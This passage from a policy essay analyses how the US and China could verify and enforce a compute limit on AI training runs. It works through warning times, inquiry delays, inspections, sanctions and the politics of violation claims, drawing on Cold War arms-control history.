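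The same disagreement would divide officials over AI. Someone who believes a three-month lead could be decisive will want to act on a small excess, while someone who expects rivals to catch up will not. Clear proof would not settle this. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly violated the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, but Hafemeister considers it militarily insignificant because it could not have helped much in shooting down American missiles.

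### How long a rival has

Warning time is the time between detecting a violation and the point at which it can no longer be countered. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The site reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 290. (The earlier table of hidden sites gave about two weeks for 10²⁶ because it used the faster 8-bit speed.)

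The limit allows the training run until day 29, although the operator may have had to report it. If the rival considers 10²⁷ operations strategically significant and notices on day 29 that the run is continuing, it has about 260 days of warning before the run reaches that size. If it learns of the run from a whistleblower on day 250, it has about 40 days.

Asking questions uses up some of that time. The abandoned American reporting rule gave companies 30 days to answer. If confirming the alarm took one day, getting a written answer took 30, and arranging and carrying out an inspection took two weeks, the inquiry would last 45 days and end on day 74, when the run had reached about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That leaves plenty of time if the danger begins at 10²⁷, but if it begins at 2 × 10²⁶, the inquiry ends 16 days too late. Waiting for a regular diplomatic meeting could add much more time,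 since the first two sessions of the US–China dialogue on AI were about two months apart.

The rival also needs time to respond. If it responds by training a similar model, and it has an equal cluster ready and a model already at the limit, it will finish about 45 days behind the violator. If it has to build the cluster first, the gap will be far longer, so a rival without spare capacity needs more warning.

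Technical progress would shorten these times:

| What changes | Time for a run worth 10²⁷ of today's operations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 290 days |
| Better algorithms need half as many operations | About 145 days |
| The site has ten times as many chips | About 29 days |
| Both | About two weeks |

The third row is close to reality, since xAI's target for Colossus 2 is 1.2 million chips. In the last row, the 45-day inquiry would end a month after the run did. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the core difficulties for verification. Spreading a run reduces warning in a different way, because the verifier needs time to recognise that several modest jobs are parts of one run.

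AI systems that do research could make algorithms improve faster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects such systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If every three months they halved the number of operations a training run needs, a run that takes 290 days now would take 18 days a year later. Whether they could do this depends largely on how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows research, which is not publicly known. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so automated researchers might still need large experiments, which would slow them down.

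The two governments could preserve some warning time by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. They could also restrict the size of linked clusters. To make a run of 10²⁶ operations last at least 90 days, they would have to keep each cluster below about 32,000 of the chips in this example. Companies would object, because they also use large clusters to serve customers.

### From questions to countermeasures

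In "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a state will not fear detection if it thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the reaction. To deter a violation, the consequences have to outweigh what the violator gains. Roberts (2001) recounts Iklé's argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé had made a similar case a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation.

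Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for an explanation. An operator who can show that a suspicious pattern of activity came from a bulk job for a customer may settle the matter in a day.

Harder cases could go to a permanent joint commission of experts from both sides. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles created one, and its record is encouraging. The Soviet Union had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty did not allow, and changed its practice after discussions in the commission. In March 1990 Soviet officials at Votkinsk refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the factory, because they objected to the procedure. The Americans modified it and the X-rays resumed. Washington and Beijing have no such body for AI training, and if they waited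 for an alarm before setting one up, they would lose more of their warning time.

If talking does not resolve the doubt, the verifier can investigate the suspicious site more closely by re-running more of the records, interviewing more staff or assigning more satellites. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a plant. A recount is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. Baker and colleagues would then allow more intrusive checks. A test that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" might reveal more, and the operator's own employees could read the declared code. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read it too. If the suspicion concerned an undeclared place, the equivalent step would be a challenge inspection, which is carried out on demand at short notice.

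In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the inquiry. This is the only step so far that stops the declared site from using up the warning time, though a hidden cluster could carry on. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over the 45-day inquiry. If only 9% of alarms were right, about ten out of eleven pauses would impose that cost on honest operators. A pause therefore makes sense only after several independent signs of cheating, unless the danger is imminent.

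A state can also suspend its own obligations. Iklé called military steps "restorative" if they only bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. If Washington responded to a secret Chinese training run by lifting the limit on its own companies, Beijing would lose the benefits of the agreement but keep its head start. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought punishment that went beyond restoration would deter better, but it requires the injured state to accept higher military spending and a more intense arms race. In AI the equivalent might be a larger computing programme combined with a ban on selling chips to the violator, though the United States already restricts those sales and so has less left to threaten.

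Sanctions need support from other countries, which may not feel endangered. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply. A country that earns money by renting data centres to Chinese companies might be just as reluctant to punish China for exceeding its declared plans if that threatens only the United States. Sanctions can still help. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said they played an important part in the decisions that Washington sought in the 1990s.

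Waiting for proof before imposing any penalty would also let a state commit many small, ambiguous violations. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for this case. Suppose each small violation is worth 5 units to the state and leaves ambiguous evidence 80% of the time. With a penalty of 8 units for each such finding, a cheating state would lose 6.4 units per violation on average, more than it gained. An honest state with a 1% chance of a false finding would lose only 0.08 units on average.

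### The inspection that nobody has requested

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to a challenge inspection at any facility in any member state, and the inspected state cannot refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no state has yet used this right.

Members may have held back from requesting inspections for several reasons. A request is a public accusation and may reveal what the accuser's spies know. The accused state may demand an inspection in return. Most members may not feel threatened enough to start a dispute, or private consultations may already have settled the cases that worried them.

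An accuser also runs a high risk of finding nothing. Suppose a state is 83% sure that a rival is cheating at a site, and that inspectors would find proof in half of the cases where it is. They would find nothing about 58% of the time. The accuser should still think it 71% likely after a failed inspection that the rival had cheated, but everyone else would have seen a failed accusation. In AI the odds of finding proof may be lower still, since an operator can stop a run before the inspectors arrive.

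The right to request an inspection may be useful even if no state has used it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) explains that inspections can deter evasion in two ways, by making detection more likely and by making evasion less valuable. A state that has to be ready for inspectors at any moment may have to run a smaller, slower secret project. A lack of requests could mean that this discouraged cheating altogether, or that states cheated and their rivals were afraid to ask.

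An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, with both sides expected to use them all. Choosing a site would then not be an accusation, and finding nothing there would be normal. This would not remove the security objections to foreign inspectors, but it would let a government that saw a 30% chance of a violation act without publicly claiming to be certain.

### When the evidence suits a government

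A government that wants to keep an agreement has reasons to play down a violation. Iklé expected that the injured state might not want to risk long-term policies that seemed more important than punishing a past evasion. During the Cold War, many American analysts thought that Washington would detect Soviet cheating and do nothing, because it lacked either the means or the will to respond.

In early 1990, after East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its own missiles of this type. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated one of the treaty's protocols. The US government pressed for the missiles' destruction but told the Senate that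 delaying the much larger START treaty over them was not in America's interest. That was probably sensible, since 72 missiles mattered little beside the 1,846 the Soviet Union had destroyed. Hafemeister adds that the Americans had not asked about such transfers during the negotiations, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles they shared with West Germany.

A government that dislikes an agreement can exaggerate the evidence of violations. In 1987 the United States accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Seismologists had estimated the size of the explosions from the shaking they caused, and the estimates depended on a correction for the different rock at American and Soviet test sites. Six US agencies split three to three over whether there had probably been a violation, and President Reagan broke the tie.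 Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 supported a larger correction, which lowered the estimates, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, believes politics shaped the accusation, because Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for a complete test ban that Washington didn't want.

Estimates of AI training involve a similar choice, because whether the 100-day run in the running example broke the limit can depend on the utilisation an agency assumes. SIPRI observes that where data leave a margin of error, institutional interests will almost certainly influence whether people choose a cautious or a hopeful reading, even if everyone is honest. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading American weapons scientists opposed a test ban and encouraged their laboratories to devise ways Moscow might hide explosions.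 AI companies that wanted a limit lifted would have a similar reason to stress every way China might be evading it, and governments would depend on those companies for much of their expertise.

Exaggeration also weakens later accusations. Iklé argued that evidence must seem authoritative and impartial to the public. In the 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts writes that they came to doubt American evidence in general. The false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 can only have deepened that doubt. Roberts also suspects that some allies found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

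Washington and Beijing could make it harder to ignore or exaggerate evidence of a violation by agreeing on rules before the first alarm. The rules would set the utilisation to assume when records are missing, the maximum false-alarm rate for each meter, and the number of independent signals that justify a visit or a pause. If experts from both countries then applied these rules to the same stored data, a government that misrepresented the result would have to contradict its own experts, although the experts could not force it to act on their findings.
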